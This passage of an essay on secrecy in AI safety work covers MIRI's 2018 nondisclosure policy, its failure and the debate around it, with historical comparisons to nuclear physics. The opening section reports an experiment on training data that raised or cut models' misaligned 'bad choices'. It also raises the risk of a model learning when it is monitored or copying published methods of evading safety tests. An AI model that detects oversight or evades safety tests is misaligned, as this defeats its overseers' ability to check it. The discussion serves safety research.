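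It also gives almost no reason to stop writing about AI risk. The extra bad examples came to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of training, roughly as many words as 37,000 long books and probably far more than everyone who debates AI strategy has ever written. Filtering reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, but the filter removed science fiction, news and general discussion of AI as well as warnings. If safety researchers stopped writing about risk, most of that text would remain, along with everything they had already published.

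Developers have better options, because they choose what goes into the training data. They can filter out warnings while people continue to read them, or leave the warnings in and add good examples. In this experiment, adding examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both was about as good as adding examples alone. Adding examples also took little training, since adding them only in the last 1 percent of the initial training gave almost the same result after further training as adding them throughout (15 percent bad choices instead of 13). The models lost between 2 and 4 percentage points on average in tests of general ability.

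Many of the good examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and explained why it decided against it. A model can't learn this reasoning if nobody writes about the danger. Writers who worry about their influence on AI could therefore describe how a trustworthy system would act in the situations they fear, as well as how a treacherous one would.

Publishing technical details carries a different risk. Tice and colleagues point out that a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. A model might also copy a published method of evading safety tests, whether or not it had learned to expect bad behaviour from AI. Developers could filter such details out of the training data, but a model that can search the web might still find them.

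## What happened to research and strategy kept private

In November 2018, MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, announced that it would stop publishing most of its research, partly because it feared helping someone build dangerous AI. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers online. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction to the risks of openness that it had seen. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the decision was useful if only because it would generate "data for the community" about its consequences. MIRI has since published its own assessment of the private work, which provides some of that data.

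### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI had begun several new lines of research the year before. Almost all modern AI learns by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a model, each meant to reduce its errors. Nobody fully understands the resulting systems, so MIRI was looking for a different foundation that would be easier to understand and to direct at a chosen goal.

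Soares did not expect this work to have practical uses soon, but he worried about later uses and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so an engineer knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish a similar discovery about AI. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An idea like that could help people build more powerful AI many years after publication, and Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find.

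He also believed that researchers think better in private. He and some of his colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas, only two of which turn out to be worth publishing, and it takes a day to judge whether an idea is safe. Checking them all before telling her colleagues would take 20 days, while discussing them privately first and checking only the two good ones would take two days.

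Explaining half-finished work also takes time, and Soares doubted that many people would benefit. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's notes, which described his discoveries about electromagnetism over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those discoveries in a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. Several years before Soares, Muehlhauser had given a similar reason for not writing up MIRI's strategy.

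Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get scientific criticism and show donors that its work was worth supporting, and other groups might waste time rediscovering what it had already found. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall. He offered little evidence for this apart from the reports from closed rooms, and said he was trying to explain his thinking, not to persuade every reader.

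Readers disagreed about the policy in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong link to the announcement. One commenter, who was planning a dissertation on AI with limited impact, said it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's work. Another pointed out that future researchers learn the field by reading what MIRI publishes, and suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. A third supported the policy because of similar problems in biosecurity, where discussing defences publicly can give attackers ideas.

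The policy also allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, wanted to collaborate with researchers elsewhere, so MIRI agreed that his research would be public by default. One supporter of the policy wrote that if everyone on a project thought it should obviously be public, they should be able to publish it without any bureaucracy. Another researcher, whom MIRI funded, published most of their work and avoided hazards instead by not pursuing ideas that seemed likely to increase risk.

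### What the private research produced

In 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. They had given up partly because the work was going too slowly for how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI was scaling back this research and looking for approaches with better odds, according to its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

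MIRI did not describe the failed work in technical detail, so outsiders can't tell which ideas it tried or whether any of them would have been dangerous to publish.

Outsiders can at least read what MIRI published in the same period. In 2020 this included Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Hubinger also compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research overall, so we can't use it to estimate how good the private work was.

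The loss of donors that Soares had feared did not stop the programme. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, roughly two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and decided it didn't need a formal fundraiser that winter.

By early 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications a higher priority than research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had been more willing to listen than it expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that MIRI's new chief executive attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone to estimate the chance of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

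MIRI did not say that secrecy had failed, although this looks like an admission that it had. In 2018, MIRI had left outreach to others because many people were already doing it and MIRI thought itself better at research. By 2024, it had changed its mind about what kind of work would help most, though one staff member still thought research was its greater strength in the long run. MIRI also now valued candour because it thought that stating its views plainly would make the danger easier to discuss, as Leahy and Alfour had argued. But a campaign to persuade governments has to be fairly public, whatever its organisers think about publishing research.

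### Forecasts that nobody can check

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI as a researcher from 2015 to 2017, was one of its most persistent critics. In a 2019 essay, she argued that people have an incentive to predict that AGI will arrive sooner than it will, and called the result a "scam". A project that promises a breakthrough within a few years can raise more money. For example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, but it did not meet that goal.

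Taylor thought secrecy protected such claims. She had heard people argue that rivals would soon build AGI, that safety-minded people therefore had to build it first, and that they had to discuss strategy in private so the rivals wouldn't get the wrong ideas. Bad reasons for a forecast are hard to detect if nobody can discuss them. The same year, Wei Dai discovered an untested assumption in private governance documents, which is a good example of what she feared.

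Some readers objected to the word "scam", which suggests fraud, when Taylor had mostly described bias. They also pointed out that incentives can work in the other direction. Many AI researchers remembered losing funding when earlier excitement about AI collapsed, so they had reason to sound cautious.

A MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, defended private discussion. He gave the example of someone who expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would work well together. Publishing that reason could prompt somebody to combine them. He added that a person with five reasons for secrecy may be able to state only three, so readers will judge the case on an incomplete list.

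Another commenter replied that forecasters could publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they were withholding. A forecaster might say that 40 percent of her case rested on technical arguments she would not share and 60 percent on historical comparisons she would. The commenter added that the more likely a private argument is to be wrong, the less harm it does to publish it. The MIRI employee mostly agreed with this. Taylor suggested that someone with a dangerous argument could show it to a third person both sides trusted. Evaluators now do roughly this for companies, and in both cases readers can't check the evidence themselves.

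She later recalled that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was convincing people that AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, or between 2022 and 2032. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. This weakens her claim that such forecasts were inflated, but not her complaint about secrecy, because in 2019 a reader who heard only the conclusion could not tell whether the private argument for it was good.

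### Secrecy between colleagues

In *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an EA Forum writer liked the idea of a single organisation, closed to outsiders, whose researchers could share ideas freely with each other without spreading hazards. But the writer thought MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role, and Taylor's recollections suggest that it wasn't always open internally.

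In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor wrote that MIRI became much more secretive around 2017. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected nonprofit that runs workshops.) She and her colleagues were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would be developed, because they thought a real conversation about the question would make AI arrive sooner.

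If this rule continued after 2018, it worked against one of the policy's main purposes, which was to let researchers share ideas with colleagues before deciding whether the ideas were dangerous. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and any pair might find a useful connection by talking. Under the rule, the executive would have to notice them all.

Defenders replied that such rules are normal for people who work on classified government projects, some of whom can't admit that a project exists. One argued that an organisation should adopt secrecy early, because it may be too late by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret. Taylor answered that the rule hid only who was working on something secret, and that knowing this would tell a rival almost nothing about how to build AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. She suspected that the rule's real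 purpose was to control people. I find her objection to the rule convincing, but the rule's poor design is weak evidence that MIRI had a bad motive.

Another commenter had the impression that many researchers preferred to say as little as possible because it was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the policy was mandatory. She left before the 2018 announcement, so she couldn't describe from experience how the later policy worked in practice.

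A member of the LessWrong team advised a friend not to accept secrets lightly, because people who know secrets often find it "too much effort" to talk to outsiders without letting something slip. They may then drop out of public debate altogether, even on subjects that aren't secret.

### Does secrecy get worse with time?

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a research laboratory, made the much broader argument that a country gains more than it gives away by publishing its research, even though doing so helps its rivals. He was writing about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, but he expected AI to be among the technologies that would require much more openness.

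His argument depends on distinguishing ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of money, politics or prestige. In open science, an outsider can attack a cherished error in a journal, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the more powerful side tends to win. For example, an engineer may think that her director's secret missile defence can't tell real warheads from decoys, but she can't ask outside experts to support her.

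Kantrowitz thought this problem grew over time, as staff saw colleagues use secrecy to hide failures and get promoted. He thought secret projects had succeeded in the Second World War because the organisations were new and the people who joined them would not yet tolerate such behaviour.

MIRI does not fit Kantrowitz's theory well. Its leaders publicly gave up on their private research within four years, even though they had come up with it themselves and announced it with great enthusiasm, and so could easily have clung to it even if it was wrong. Kantrowitz could reply that four years is too short for the damage from secrecy to appear.

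His evidence is also thin. A reviewer on the EA Forum found the argument convincing but said it had few concrete examples and even fewer sources, and that private companies often develop products in secret without failing. A commenter added that the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, had not obviously become worse at its work after decades of secrecy. The reviewer agreed that the most important uncertainty was whether the harm from secrecy keeps growing or stays about the same.

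Suppose secrecy brings an organisation 10 units of benefit a year and does 3 units of harm in the first year. If the harm stays at 3 units a year, secrecy remains worthwhile indefinitely. If it rises by 1 unit each year, it exceeds the benefit from the ninth year, and by the end of the fifteenth the organisation has lost everything it gained. After five years, the project would look like a clear success in both cases.

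Both sides cite the NSA. Kantrowitz pointed out that the agency had objected to public research by a handful of mathematicians because it feared they would reveal weaknesses in other countries' codes. He argued that if a few open researchers could find weaknesses that foreign governments had missed, they might also find some that the NSA had missed. The commenter answered that the NSA had probably discovered an important codebreaking technique years before anyone published it.

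*Security Classification of Information* gives a clearer example of delayed harm from secrecy. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission was needlessly secretive about radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which probably contributed a good deal to its loss of public credibility. A frontier AI company that hides risks could similarly lose trust just when it needs people to believe a warning.

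### The nuclear physicists

Secrecy may have worked better for the physicists who withheld results on nuclear fission around 1940. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results that could help create a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and in April published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. German physicists wrote to their government about nuclear energy the same month.

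A second attempt in 1940 went better. American physicists set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them, and authors agreed to delay publication. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and kept the result secret. The German physicist Walther Bothe later found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. If Fermi had published his group's result, Bothe might have discovered the mistake.

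The EA Forum commenter who defended the NSA thought the physicists' discretion helped give the American bomb project a decisive lead. That is plausible, but Germany also spent far less on its project, so it is hard to say how much difference the discretion made.

The physicists had several advantages that people who debate AI strategy lack. Few people could do the relevant experiments, and most of their American papers went to a small number of journals. Once the war began, nearly everyone involved wanted the same side to win, and several leading physicists were refugees from fascism. The most dangerous results were specific measurements, which an author could withhold while still discussing physics in general. Journals could also record when a paper arrived, so its authors would get credit after the war. Thousands of people can post an argument about AI online, and some of them work for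 competing companies. The argument itself may also be hazardous, which makes it harder to discuss the subject while withholding the dangerous part.

Even so, the lack of publications was itself a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

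The secrecy also continued after the war, as Edward Teller later observed. According to *Secrecy versus Openness*, his colleague Robert Oppenheimer had introduced the first formal secrecy rules at the Los Alamos laboratory in November 1943 and promised to make them "as little burdensome as possible". By 1989, in *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, Teller wanted less secrecy and a limit on how long it could last, even though he had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb and still wanted to protect the details of military operations.

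### How much one organisation's history can show

The failure of MIRI's private research is only weak evidence that secrecy does harm, because most very ambitious research fails. Suppose 90 percent of such projects fail when done in the open, and someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that secrecy raises the failure rate to 95 percent and a 50 percent chance that it makes no difference. After seeing one secret project fail, they should raise their estimate of the chance that secrecy does harm from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

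We don't know whether secrecy held back MIRI's research, because nobody ran the same project in public for comparison. If MIRI had published its ideas, an outsider might have found a fatal flaw in a few months, or nobody might have read them. We also don't know whether secrecy prevented any harm. Ideas that did little for safety may have been equally useless for building more powerful AI, in which case they didn't need to be secret, but only people who have seen the work can judge that.

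The loss to other researchers is clearer. Someone who now wants to replace gradient descent with a more understandable method can't learn from MIRI's mistakes and may repeat them. Outsiders might have been able to help Soares work out whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had applied it badly.

We can learn less from this case about private strategy, because MIRI was unusually open about its own. It published its reasons for secrecy, the drawbacks it expected, its admission of failure and its change of direction. If it had kept all of this private too, it could have dropped the project without anyone outside knowing. Other organisations may have done so, which means the secret projects people know about are probably not typical. Governments, for example, eventually publicise secret projects that produce a bomb but have little reason to mention those that produce nothing.
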